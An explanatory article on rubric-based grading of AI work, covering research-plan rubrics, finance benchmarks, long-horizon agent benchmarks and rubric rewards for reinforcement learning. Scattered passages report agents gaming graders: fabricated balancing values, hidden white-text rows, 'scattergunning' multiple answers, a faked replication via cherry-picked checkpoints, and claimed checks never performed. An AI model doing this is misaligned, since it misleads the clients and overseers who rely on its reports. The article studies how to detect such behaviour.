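Some of these criteria describe the particular method used in the paper. One problem in the study is to find an automatic way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. The improvements must draw on the models' experience with the tools. One criterion also requires a trial-and-error process that imitates how people learn to use tools, though the problem doesn't mention one. A plan that analyzed records of past failed attempts could solve the problem and still miss this criterion.

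The experts considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan. On average, each rubric has one or two criteria that they did not consider necessary, and a plan can lose points on those for a reasonable choice.

The reference solutions also scored poorly, even though they came from the same papers as the criteria. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded them, they satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the summaries, which left out important details. Whatever the cause, a low score on such a rubric is weak evidence that the underlying research idea is bad.

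The training also seems to have taught more than the methods of particular papers. The model trained on medical papers improved by a relative 15% on machine-learning problems, where few medical methods would apply. It may have learned general habits, such as specifying details and controlling for other explanations. But judge models graded this test using rubrics made in the same way, so the result is weaker evidence than the experts' choices.

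Whether a narrow criterion is unfair also depends on the task. In PaperBench, agents have to repeat the paper's experiment, so a different method may not count as a replication. Even in replication tasks, a criterion can be too precise. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) hid the original figure from the model that wrote the rubric so that the criteria would not depend on exact values. When the task is to answer a question, there is less reason to require the paper's method.

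Rubric writers can list acceptable alternatives in advance, as in PaperBenchX, or accept any equivalent evidence, as in PhysClosureBench. Accepting any equivalent evidence covers methods no expert thought to list, but the judge then has to decide whether an unfamiliar method is valid.

Another approach is to take fewer criteria from the paper. *PaperGym* (2026) combines criteria based only on the research question with others based on both the question and the paper's answer. The first set should favor the paper's method less, unless the model writing the criteria learned about the paper in training. *RubricAtlas* (2026) groups yes-or-no checks under questions derived from many expert reports. It also measures how the choice of reference report changes the scores and rankings of AI research agents.

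Graders can also use a rubric without a reference answer. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 178 real requests that scientists and other users had sent to an AI research service. Most came with files, and none had a reference answer. Nine models attempted every request, and three judge models scored their responses on the same eight qualities, including scientific accuracy and communication.

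This design does not favor any published method, and the judges still scored every model lower on accuracy than on communication, with averages of 6.22 and 7.33 out of 10. They also reported exaggerated claims in 31.4% of their assessments. But without a reference, the scores depended heavily on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall average, 8.04, yet two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first. No model averaged 8 or more with all three judges, where 8 meant work that a scientist would accept with minor edits.

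## How are financial analyses and models graded?

Financial work gives a grader more to check against than most research does, because published accounts supply many of the inputs and analysts share standard formulas. But a correct final figure is not enough, since a valuation is often a spreadsheet that colleagues will reuse when new results come out. The grader also asks where the inputs came from, why the analyst chose the assumptions, and whether a colleague could trace and update the formulas. Compliance also requires that the analyst not promise a return or invent a missing figure.

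### How one wrong input spreads

Suppose a client asks an AI model for a spreadsheet to value a share in a furniture maker. The client tells the model to assume that revenue will grow by 4% a year, that a tenth of revenue will become free cash flow, and that investors require a return of 12%. The company has $15 million of debt and 5 million shares. Its latest annual report gives revenue of $50 million, but the model opens the previous year's report by mistake and enters $40 million.

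| Figure | Calculation | Correct | With the wrong revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's revenue | From the annual report | $50 million | $40 million |
| Next year's revenue | × 1.04 | $52 million | $41.6 million |
| Next year's free cash flow | × 10% | $5.2 million | $4.16 million |
| Value of the business | ÷ (0.12 − 0.04) | $65 million | $52 million |
| Value to shareholders | − $15 million | $50 million | $37 million |
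| Value per share | ÷ 5 million | $10.00 | $7.40 |

One mistake makes all six figures wrong. The error also grows from 20% of revenue to 26% of the value per share, because the debt stays the same.

A rubric with a fixed answer for each figure would punish the mistake six times. Carry-forward credit avoids this by checking each later step against the output's own earlier figures:

| Criterion | Weight |
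|---|---|
| Takes last year's revenue ($50 million) from the latest annual report | 5 |
| Calculates free cash flow correctly from its own revenue figure | 2 |
| Calculates the value of the business correctly from its own cash flow figure | 2 |
| Calculates the value per share correctly from its own value of the business | 2 |
| Keeps every assumption in a labelled input cell | 2 |
| Updates the value per share when a colleague changes any input | 4 |
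| Compares the 4% growth assumption with the company's past growth | 2 |
| Promises no investment return | 1 |

If the spreadsheet is otherwise sound, it fails only the first criterion and earns 15 of the 20 points. If the three calculation criteria instead required $5.2 million, $65 million and $10.00, the same spreadsheet would earn 9 points.

The mild penalty is reasonable only because the formulas work. Correcting the revenue cell also corrects every figure below it, and lowering growth to 3% changes the value per share to $8.44. If the AI model had entered the results as plain numbers, a colleague would have to redo each step.

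Carry-forward credit has drawbacks, however. An output can score 75% and still lead a client to sell at the wrong price of $7.40, so the first criterion should perhaps be gating if nobody will check the spreadsheet before the client uses it. Grading is also harder, because the grader has to recalculate every step from whatever number the output used.

### PRBench: advice that another professional can check

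Many financial questions call for written advice instead of a spreadsheet. PRBench has 600 finance tasks of this kind. Akyürek and colleagues required the writers to have a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts or at least six years of experience. Their rubrics contain 10,264 criteria, with a median of 16 per task, in seven categories:

| Category | What the grader looks for |
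|---|---|
| Financial accuracy | Correct facts, calculations and accounting principles |
| Process transparency and auditability | Formulas, steps or references that let another professional reproduce the answer |
| Handling uncertainty | Stated assumptions, clarifying questions or alternative scenarios |
| Practical utility | Specific next steps |
| Risk and regulatory disclosure | Relevant financial and compliance risks |
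| Supplemental insight | Exceptions and other information that make the answer reliable |
| Instruction following | An answer that suits the user's role, location and situation |

One task asks how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum in a market shock without a forced sale of assets. The ratio is the bank's easily sold assets divided by the cash it would pay out over 30 days of stress. Stating this formula earns 10 points. Naming all four steps of a response plan also earns 10, but an answer that names only three gets nothing on that criterion. Splitting the criterion would have given partial credit for a nearly complete plan.

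In November 2025, the best of 20 models scored 0.51 on the finance tasks and 0.39 on the 300 hardest. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro ranked at the top. The score on the hardest tasks is low partly because the researchers chose those tasks by these same models' average scores. The models were better at following instructions and giving practical help than at showing their work, and they often reached a correct conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning.

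Web search did not reliably improve scores. On the hard finance tasks, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.266 to 0.207 and GPT-5's from 0.394 to 0.382, while o3 and Grok 4 Fast gained slightly. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses to answers that relied on outside sources at the expense of a coherent argument. These figures come from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

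### FrontierFinance: building a spreadsheet from scratch

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Kensho Technologies and S&P Global, tests AI agents on 25 longer tasks, five for each of five standard types of financial spreadsheet. In one task, the agent evaluates a leveraged buyout (a purchase financed largely with debt) of the games publisher Electronic Arts. The agent has to find the company's filings, build the spreadsheet and write a slide presentation for an investment committee.

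The rubric starts with a gate. A buyout spreadsheet scores 0 if it uses the wrong filing, the wrong fiscal period or a mixture of periods. For the benchmark as a whole, the gate also covers spreadsheets that contain only typed-in values. An output that passes then earns points on a scale for each item. For example, the buyout rubric scores the link between interest and debt as follows:

| Points | What the spreadsheet does |
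|---|---|
| 30 | Takes interest from the debt schedule and handles the circular calculation with a working switch |
| 15 | Takes interest from the debt schedule but does not handle the circularity |
| 5 | Uses typed-in interest that does not change with the debt |
| 0 | Has no interest figure, a wrong one or a broken link |

The calculation is circular because interest reduces the cash available to repay debt, and the remaining debt determines the interest. A switch lets a colleague turn the loop off if it produces errors.

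Krumdick and colleagues designed the points to reflect how much work a human would need to fix each error, which helps explain why an agent can lose points in several places for one shortcut. An agent that types in the interest instead of calculating it loses 25 points for the missing link, 30 for the interest calculation and 20 for the missing switch, or 75 out of 940. Somebody would have to build all three parts, so penalizing the agent three times is easier to defend than repeatedly penalizing a single wrong revenue figure. But the three items overlap heavily, and the rubric's total depends on how finely its writer divided the job.

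Finance professionals completed ten of the tasks, and human graders compared their work with that of two AI agents:

| | Professionals | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Tasks with the highest score | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Spreadsheets easier to rebuild than to repair | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average hours per task | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

With only ten tasks, the professionals' 6-point lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance, though their 15-point lead over Opus 4.6 is less likely to be. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so neither gap applies to current models.

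A finance expert graded the professionals' spreadsheets, while trained data annotators graded the agents' under an analyst's supervision. The annotators applied the rubric consistently, but they may still have been stricter or more lenient than the expert. The professionals had two to five years of experience, worked without pay and agreed not to use their usual plug-ins. Both they and the agents saw the rubric in advance, so the test measures how well they could meet stated standards, not whether they would have thought of those standards themselves.

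The professionals and the agents made different kinds of errors. The professionals' spreadsheets mostly worked, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, such as those that assumed a fixed growth rate for no clear reason. The agents were good at finding information but weak at building formulas. One agent created about 88 hidden rows, with labels missing or in white text, to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a built-in function. Some balance sheets balanced only because the agent had inserted implausible, made-up values. A grader who looked only at the totals would have missed both problems.

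### The same judge with and without a rubric

Human grading took more than 2.5 hours per task, so Krumdick and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. In one version, it gave each spreadsheet a single score from 0 to 100, using a short guide written by someone without financial expertise. In the other, it scored each spreadsheet category by category with the full rubric. The correlation between its scores and the human grades was 0.204 with the short guide and 0.627 with the full rubric.

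That is good evidence that the rubric-guided procedure helped, but it does not show how much the experts' criteria contributed, because the judge also worked through the spreadsheet in stages. Doing so might have improved its grades even with a generic list of categories. The human grades covered at most 30 spreadsheets, too few to measure either correlation precisely.

Even with the rubric, the judge's scores were too high. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0% over all 25 tasks, while human graders gave them 70.9% and 61.8% on the ten tasks they graded. The judge also seemed to favor spreadsheets made by Sonnet 4.6 itself. A developer who used these scores to decide which spreadsheets were ready for a client would approve too many.

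### Rubrics for a role or a recurring job

A rubric like the one for Electronic Arts takes an expert many hours to write. FinProBench and FinEvo-Bench reduce this work by reusing criteria, since credit reports on different companies have to meet mostly the same standards.

For *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,723 documents by practitioners in China's financial industry, covering 57 occupations. A language model extracted the standards that each document seemed to follow and kept those that appeared in at least 60% of the documents for a role. The first release has 20 tasks for 20 roles. Each task has 38 to 49 criteria, with a median of 43. About 65% of the criteria come from the role's shared rubric, and the rest are specific to the task.

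This method can recover standards that a task prompt never mentions, such as the risk section that analysts' reports routinely include. The benefit was largest for specialized roles. In a test on documents the method had not used, its rubrics covered 99.1% of the professional standards for these roles, compared with 78.0% for rubrics a model wrote from the prompt alone. For roles whose documents are common online, the figures were almost equal, at 90.7% and 89.2%. But frequency is an imperfect guide to quality. A disclaimer may appear in most reports because everyone copies it, while a sharp analysis of one company's debt may be rare.

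The practitioners' documents averaged 73.7 out of 100, and three AI agents scored between 69.6 and 70.3. Wang and colleagues used only the shared role rubrics for this comparison, because the task-specific criteria came from the practitioners' documents. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The practitioners led on structure, data accuracy, compliance and presentation, while the agent Qoder led on depth of analysis and risk disclosure. Judge models did all the grading, and no independent practitioners checked whether the criteria or the scores were right.

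*FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relies on experts instead. The benchmark has 20 recurring jobs, such as reviewing a borrower or calculating an insurance payout, with six cases for each. For each job, one expert drafts a 100-point rubric. A second expert applies it to all six cases to find criteria that do not fit, and the two settle any conflict before the experiments begin.

In one case, a materials company wants a credit line of 120 million yuan. Its revenue has risen by 25%, but its operating cash flow is negative, the amount customers owe it has grown by 75%, and one-off gains equal 38% of its net profit. A report can earn up to five points for assessing the quality of these earnings. It gets all five if it calculates and interprets three measures of how much of the profit is recurring and received as cash, three points if it does this for two measures, and one point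 for one. Its percentages may differ from the expected ones by just under half a percentage point. It may also use another valid convention if it states which one.

The reference answer recommends lending 60 million yuan with collateral, but a different recommendation can earn full credit if the evidence supports it. The rubric also checks for compliance problems, including invented figures, a guarantee of approval and a failure to say that the report is not the final credit decision. In another of the six cases, the borrower supplies only three files, and the agent should mark the missing analyses as unavailable. Filling the gaps with estimates breaks a compliance rule.

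A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded 120 reports, and its scores differed from a financial expert's by 1.6 points on average and by no more than 5. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on the scores themselves, was 0.95. Agreement was much closer than in FrontierFinance, perhaps because the judge read reports with the source files at hand instead of tracing formulas through a spreadsheet. But only one expert took part, and another might have applied the rubric differently.

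Deng and colleagues built the benchmark to test whether agents improve with experience. Agents that kept notes between cases scored 9 to 19 points higher than the same agents with their memory wiped. The judge's feedback after each case was based on the same rubric that determined the final score. Report quality, which includes presentation and completeness, improved the most. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what earns points on the rubric rather than from better financial judgement.

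### Can a model write the rubric?

Even with reuse, someone must write criteria for each new question, and in finance the correct values change with every new filing. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had experts write general guidance once and had models write the individual rubrics. GPT-5.6 Sol researches the expected values, using only sources available by a stated cutoff date. Claude Opus 5 then reopens every source and recalculates every value. A program enforces fixed rules, such as requiring the results the user requested to carry more than half of the 100 points. Neither model has access to a reference answer or the outputs the rubric will grade.

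Three of the team's in-house analysts compared these rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 queries and, without knowing which was which, chose the rubric they would rather grade with. The queries came from BigFinanceBench, Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, and a second benchmark called FrontierFinance, which is unrelated to Krumdick and colleagues' work.

| Source of the queries | Votes for the generated rubric | Ties | Votes for the expert rubric |
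|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| The other FrontierFinance | 42 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance Agent | 33 | 2 | 10 |
| All 45 queries | 107 | 7 | 21 |

There were only five queries where most of the analysts preferred the expert rubric. Four were from Finance Agent, where the generated rubrics had 14 to 25 rows and the expert rubrics had 5 to 9. In one of these, about a company's new chief executive, half the points were for the executive's name and start date, although most of the question was about the share price. The fifth query was from BigFinanceBench, where the generated rubric had only 3 rows and the expert rubric had 12.

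Longer rubrics did not win most of these votes, even though judge models and people can mistake length for thoroughness. The generated rubric received 39 of 54 votes (72%) on queries where it had more rows, and 68 of 81 (84%) on the others. Across the review, the longer rubric won at most 47 of the 128 votes that were not ties. Length could still have had some influence, because most of the longer generated rubrics were for Finance Agent queries, which may differ in other ways.

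The analysts disagreed about what a rubric should reward. One disliked giving points for inputs and intermediate steps that the user had not requested. Another wanted credit for each step, so that a grader could see where a calculation went wrong. This analyst cast all six of their votes for expert rubrics on BigFinanceBench queries where the experts had scored every step. A firm could reasonably choose either approach, depending on whether it needs an answer or wants to diagnose a model's errors.

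Some of the expert rubrics also contained mistakes. The rubric for the restaurant chain Shake Shack included head-office costs in a profit measure that excludes them. The Intel rubric listed two divisions' revenue as falling when it had grown, and the Tesla rubric had a figure from the wrong quarter. Two analysts noticed all three errors. The third analyst preferred the expert rubric for Shake Shack and did not comment on the values, so an experienced reader can approve a rubric that contains a wrong answer.

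The main limit of this review is that the analysts said which rubric they would rather use but did not grade outputs with both. They also work for the team that built the system, and two of them used an AI assistant to check figures. They could tell that the rubrics came from different sources because the generated ones allotted points in tenths and the expert ones used whole numbers. Lee and colleagues ran a separate check on ten finance tasks from ProfBench. Judge models using the generated rubrics put 22 of 26 pairs of answers in the same order as human graders, compared with 20 for the best competing method. That difference is too small to show which method is better.

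Lee and colleagues also released 100 new queries with generated rubrics. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the model that wrote them, scored 77.3%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that a weaker model can write a useful test for a stronger one. But no expert verified the answers, and some of the roughly 23 points GPT-6 Astra lost could come from errors in the rubrics or from a different reading of an ambiguous question.

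One of the analysts faulted both sources for not giving carry-forward credit when a later step correctly used a wrong figure from an earlier step.

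## How can a task that takes hours or days be scored?

In longer tasks, later steps depend more on earlier ones. Suppose the bakery's buyer asks an AI agent to prepare the whole purchase instead of a one-page memo. The agent has to read the accounts, the leases and two years of email, build a valuation spreadsheet, draft an offer letter and write a summary for the buyer's bank. Researchers call this a long-horizon task, meaning one with many dependent steps that would take a skilled person hours or days.

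Such a task is harder to grade than a memo. The agent can reach a sound price by many routes, such as from tax returns or from bank statements, so a rubric that requires one route will fail good work. If the agent misreads the rent in a lease, the error spreads to the spreadsheet, the letter and the summary. The grader has to open all three files, because each may look fine on its own even when the letter and the spreadsheet give different prices. The agent may also claim in its closing message that it checked the accounts against the bank statements when it never opened the statements.

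### Nearly right on everything

Small failure rates also add up. Suppose the job has 20 requirements and the agent meets each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average it meets 19 of the 20, or 95%. The probability that it meets all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The same agent therefore scores 95% when graded on the share of requirements it meets, weighted equally, and 36% when it must meet every requirement. It would have to meet each requirement about 99.7% of the time to finish the whole job 95% of the time.

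In practice, failures are rarely independent. Misreading one lease can make an agent fail five criteria, while an agent that understands the lease may pass all five. This clustering raises the chance of a perfect attempt above 36% without changing the average, so neither figure can be calculated from the other.

### What the grader has to read

A rubric for a long task can have outcome criteria, process criteria or both. Outcome criteria describe the final result, such as the price in the letter. Process criteria describe the steps the agent took, such as comparing the accounts with the bank statements.

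| What the rubric grades | What the grader reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The request, the final message and every file the agent created or changed | A plausible result produced by a shortcut |
| Process | The record of the agent's steps and what each one returned | A careful attempt that ends in the wrong result |
| Both | All of this, sometimes with a fresh run of the agent's code | Less, but grading takes longer and the judge model can lose track of a long record |

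The main advantage of outcome grading is that it leaves the agent free to choose its method. Its weakness is that some shortcuts are hard to detect from the result. In FrontierFinance, for example, some spreadsheets balanced only because an agent had typed in made-up values. The fresh run in PaperBench and the full record of commands in sudo L7 are two ways to catch such shortcuts.

Grading the process can also catch a result that only looks correct. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes an agent's attempt to reproduce a 2002 figure in which a small neural network learns to produce a regular rhythm. The agent could not get the training to work, so it chose starting values that pushed the network toward the rhythm and then picked a saved version that happened to show it. The finished plot could pass for a replication, and a grader could tell only from the code and the record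 of the agent's work that the network had not learned the rhythm in the way the 2002 paper describes.

### GDPval: which piece of work is better?

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does not use rubrics in its main evaluation. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and an agent may have to read up to 38 files and produce a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a technical drawing.

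Graders compare finished pieces of work. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts from the relevant occupation saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested at the time, matched or beat the human professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

This method suits work whose quality depends partly on layout and style, which are hard to write down as criteria. It also takes a lot of expert time. Each model needs 1,980 comparisons, nine for each of the 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed on the better deliverable 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. The experts could sometimes guess which model had produced a file, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

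Presentation also affected the results. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them, and made some other improvements to its set-up. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the new prompt raised the model's win rate by five percentage points.

Current results come mostly from other organizations, which use judge models:

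| Who runs the test | How it grades | Leading models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models | A panel of judge models compares pairs of deliverables | Claude Opus 5.5 (1866), Muse Wonder Full (1857), Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) |
| Mercor | One judge model gives each deliverable a score | Claude Opus 5.5 (88.3%), Muse Wonder 1.0 (87.0%) |

The first row, from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, gives Elo ratings, which come from chess. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 266 points higher would win about 82% of comparisons with it. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the top three models is uncertain.

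Neither row shows how close the models are to professionals. The Elo ratings compare models with each other, and the 88.3% in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* is an average score, not a share of wins against a person. Opus 5.5 scored only 75.8% on an extended version with 132 new tasks written by Mercor's experts. The new tasks may be harder, or models may have learned from the public ones.

An outcome grade also gives little information about why a model did badly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the test. Astra took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45. With fewer turns, an agent has fewer chances to check its files, but the ratings alone don't show that this caused the drop.

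GDPval prompts also supply the full context for a task, which most jobs don't. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark whose deliverables include credit memos and appeal letters, instead gives the agent a brief request and a large workspace. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric.

### APEX-Agents: every criterion or nothing

Mercor's own benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), also requires an agent to meet every criterion. To build it, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 5 to 10 days on each of 33 invented projects, sending emails and producing documents as they would for a client. This left about 166 files per project, and experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files.

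The rubrics average 4.06 criteria per task, and failing any one criterion fails the task. A judge model reads the request, the output and a log of what the agent changed, but not the steps the agent took. The judge matched experts' verdicts on 98.5% of the 747 criteria checked.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score. It met 39.5% of criteria on average but met every criterion, and so passed, in only 24.0% of attempts. If every task had four criteria and the model met each one independently 39.5% of the time, it would pass about 2% of attempts. The actual rate is much higher, evidently because some tasks were within its reach and others were not. Likewise, over eight attempts, the model passed 36.7% of tasks at least once and 13.4% every time. If every attempt at every task had the same 24% chance of passing, those figures would be 89% and almost zero.

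*BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival investment banking benchmark, objects that the banking tasks in APEX-Agents take people only 1.36 hours on average and that only 17% require a file. Many have a single number as the answer. Vidgen and colleagues had already pointed out when they introduced APEX-Agents that an agent can get such a number right only by satisfying many constraints and updating many intermediate values. Such tasks can therefore be difficult, but grading only a single number gives no credit for a nearly complete calculation and leaves most of a banker's deliverables untested.

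The short criteria also had a loophole. They checked only whether the output included the right answer, so an agent could give several answers and pass if one was right. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this scattergunning and report discovering it in July 2026. Even an accurate judge would pass such an output, because it does include the right answer.

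Experts audited the 240 tasks in version 1.1 to make sure each has one correct answer. A new judge gives no credit for a criterion if the agent hedged its answer. As a result, the judge now wrongly fails 8.0% of the criteria that an output meets, up from 5.3%. If those errors were independent, an output that meets all four of its criteria would pass only 72% of the time. The best current scores are higher than that, so the errors probably cluster, or the sample used to measure them was unusually hard to grade.

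Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. It checks each document against the sources and gives no credit to any that contains a material fabrication, even one that meets every criterion.

Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version in September with 68.6%. By late November, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%, with margins of error above four points. These scores are not comparable with January's, because the tasks are now clearer. Scores also depend on the set-up. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran APEX-Agents with each model's default reasoning effort and an older set of tools, and warns against comparing its scores with those on the public leaderboard.

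Bennett and colleagues also examined the agents' actions, which help explain the failures. An email often contains the clue to the right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93.1% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although they were told that files and messages might contain the context they needed. A developer who saw only the final number could not tell whether an agent had never looked or had looked and then miscalculated. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* now describes the rubrics as covering both the final deliverables and the agent's steps.

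### Which steps earned the score?

A single score is enough to rank agents, but it is a coarse signal for training them. GRPO compares attempts within a group and gives each one an advantage, which is positive if the attempt scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Training then applies that advantage equally to everything the agent wrote in the attempt, making all of it more likely or less likely. But a successful attempt can contain useless steps, and a failed one can consist mostly of good steps. Deciding which steps deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment.

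Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, use a rubric to do this. They trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps in which an agent handles everyday requests by writing code. The training never used AppWorld's own tests of whether a task succeeded. For each task, the method works as follows:

1. The agent makes six attempts.
2. A judge model, GPT-5.4, writes criteria from the request and then adds more after reading each attempt. It merges duplicates.
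3. The judge marks each attempt on each criterion as pass, fail or not applicable, and cites the steps that decided the verdict.
4. The method drops any criterion that no attempt failed, since it cannot separate them.
5. The attempt's reward is (passes − fails) ÷ (passes + fails), which GRPO turns into an advantage, A.
6. The method divides that advantage among the steps.

For the last stage, each step gets a quality score Q, the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. A step that no criterion cites gets the average Q. The step's weight w is Q if A is positive or zero, and 1 − Q if A is negative. The advantage applied to each token (a word or part of a word) in step j is

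aⱼ = A × N × wⱼ ÷ (nⱼ × Σw),

where nⱼ is the number of tokens in the step and N is the number in all steps.

Suppose the agent has to pay a friend back for dinner, and its attempt has three steps of 100 tokens each. It finds the right amount (Q = 1), finds the friend's account after a wasteful search (Q = 0.5), and sends the money without checking whether it has already paid (Q = 0). The other attempts were worse, so A is +1. Standard GRPO would encourage all three steps equally, giving each a value of 1, while DRACO gives them 2, 1 and 0. If A were −1, the DRACO values would be 0, −1 and −2, so the payment step would get most of the penalty. In both cases the total is the same as under standard GRPO, and a longer step gets no extra credit for its length.

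AppWorld's tests then measured success on 168 new tasks. Each figure averages three versions saved late in one training run:

| Training | Tasks completed | Completed in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 47.6% |
| AppWorld's own tests as the reward | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 64.7% |
| Fixed rubric with credit for steps | 81.9% | 65.5% |
| Rubrics written from the attempts | 82.1% | 66.3% |
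| DRACO (both) | 85.3% | 72.8% |

DRACO gained 15.9 points with no information about whether a task had succeeded, since the tests played no part in the reward. This is strong evidence that rubrics can train an agent on long tasks. But a fixed rubric with no credit for steps gained 11.7 points, and even random rewards brought the score to 74.0%. Adding credit for steps to the tailored rubrics raised the score by 3.2 points, but this smaller gain is uncertain because Gandhi and colleagues did not repeat the training to measure how much results vary. On 417 harder tasks, DRACO led the plain fixed rubric by only one point, 61.5% to 60.5%.

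The tailored rubrics also gave agents more to learn from. After about 25 rounds of training, agents trained on the fixed rubric met around 95% of its criteria, which left little difference in score between attempts. New criteria kept the average score below 75%.

### Paying for progress in failed attempts

DRACO needs a strong judge model, which cost about $1,600 for 100 rounds of training. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a library of criteria for each type of task before training starts. Training then needs no judge model, because the verdicts depend on what visibly changes in the environment after each action.

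The motive for rewarding more than final success is that models new to a long task almost never succeed. When a small Qwen model attempted several kinds of long task, 96.5% of its attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. Rewarding only success would teach the model nothing from those groups. Yet human annotators and a judge model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried a useful signal.

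The library has three kinds of criteria. Suppose an agent in a simulated house has to heat an egg and put it on the table. An evidence criterion rewards the agent for discovering that the egg is in the fridge, and an execution criterion rewards it for heating the egg. An invalidity criterion penalizes a command that the simulator cannot carry out.

Paying for every action that meets a criterion creates a problem, since the agent could pick up the egg, put it down and pick it up again. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine two rewards for each step:

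step reward = 0.2 × (points for everything the step did) + 0.8 × (points for conditions met for the first time).

Picking up the egg earns full points the first time and a fifth of them after that. Training also uses the final success or failure, so the method grades both process and outcome.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TRCA completed 92.0% of tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated house, compared with 77.9% for standard GRPO. In WebShop, a simulated online store, TRCA completed 78.4% and GRPO 71.4%. GraphGPO, which traces credit back from successful attempts, reached 91.7% in ALFWorld and 75.5% in WebShop. The difference between TRCA and GraphGPO in ALFWorld is well within the variation between training runs, so GraphGPO eventually did about as well there even though it depends on successes, which are scarce at first.

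The approach also relies on an environment that reports what each action changed, such as a simulator that reports when an egg is hot. There is no comparable signal for whether an agent has understood a lease, so extending the method to professional work would probably require a judge model again.

### Training an agent to replicate research

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* deals with tasks that have no such signal. An agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and must reproduce the figure within an hour, using a fraction of a GPU. The original experiment is often too large for those limits, so the agent must design a smaller version that tests the same claim. The researchers trained an agent called Faraday on 242 of these tasks. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that directs a much larger coding agent.

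The judge, a coding agent based on GPT-5.5, has ten minutes to read the code, the full record of the attempt and the original figure. It can also rerun the code. Using a rubric written for that task, it gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions and averages them:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really implements and tests what the paper describes
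- how well the agent used its limited computing time
- whether the agent acted with integrity, which includes following its instructions and not cheating.

The first two dimensions concern the outcome and the other three mostly the process.

Scores used for training must be steady, because GRPO uses only the differences within a group. If eight attempts are equally good, every difference between their scores is judging error, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges those errors to the size of real differences. The researchers therefore averaged three judgements of each attempt, which cuts the variance of the errors to a third if they are independent. A judge with the same general instructions for every task needed eight judgements to be as steady. The researchers' judge also weighted the agent's turns by how much credit each deserved, without changing the total, much as DRACO does.

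A rubric judge can score consistently and still be wrong. The rank correlation was 0.66 between two runs of the rubric judge, 0.30 between two human experts, and only 0.19 between the rubric judge and the experts. The test used tasks on which the rubric judge and the general judge disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

This judge scored Faraday higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks Faraday had trained on, and on 60% of 68 new tasks from other sciences. Human experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had chosen cases in which the judge gave Faraday a large lead. The result supports the judge's scores when the gap is large, but doesn't show whether experts would prefer Faraday on average. Researchers from four of the original papers praised parts of Faraday's work, though some criticized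 needlessly complicated code and a test problem that was probably too easy.

### The look of diligence

If process criteria reward an agent for checking its work, it may learn to perform checks that could never fail. In the bakery purchase, it could open the bank statements and write "reconciled with the accounts" without comparing the two. A judge that reads only the record might pass this. If that judge also cites the steps behind its score, training would reinforce the empty check specifically.

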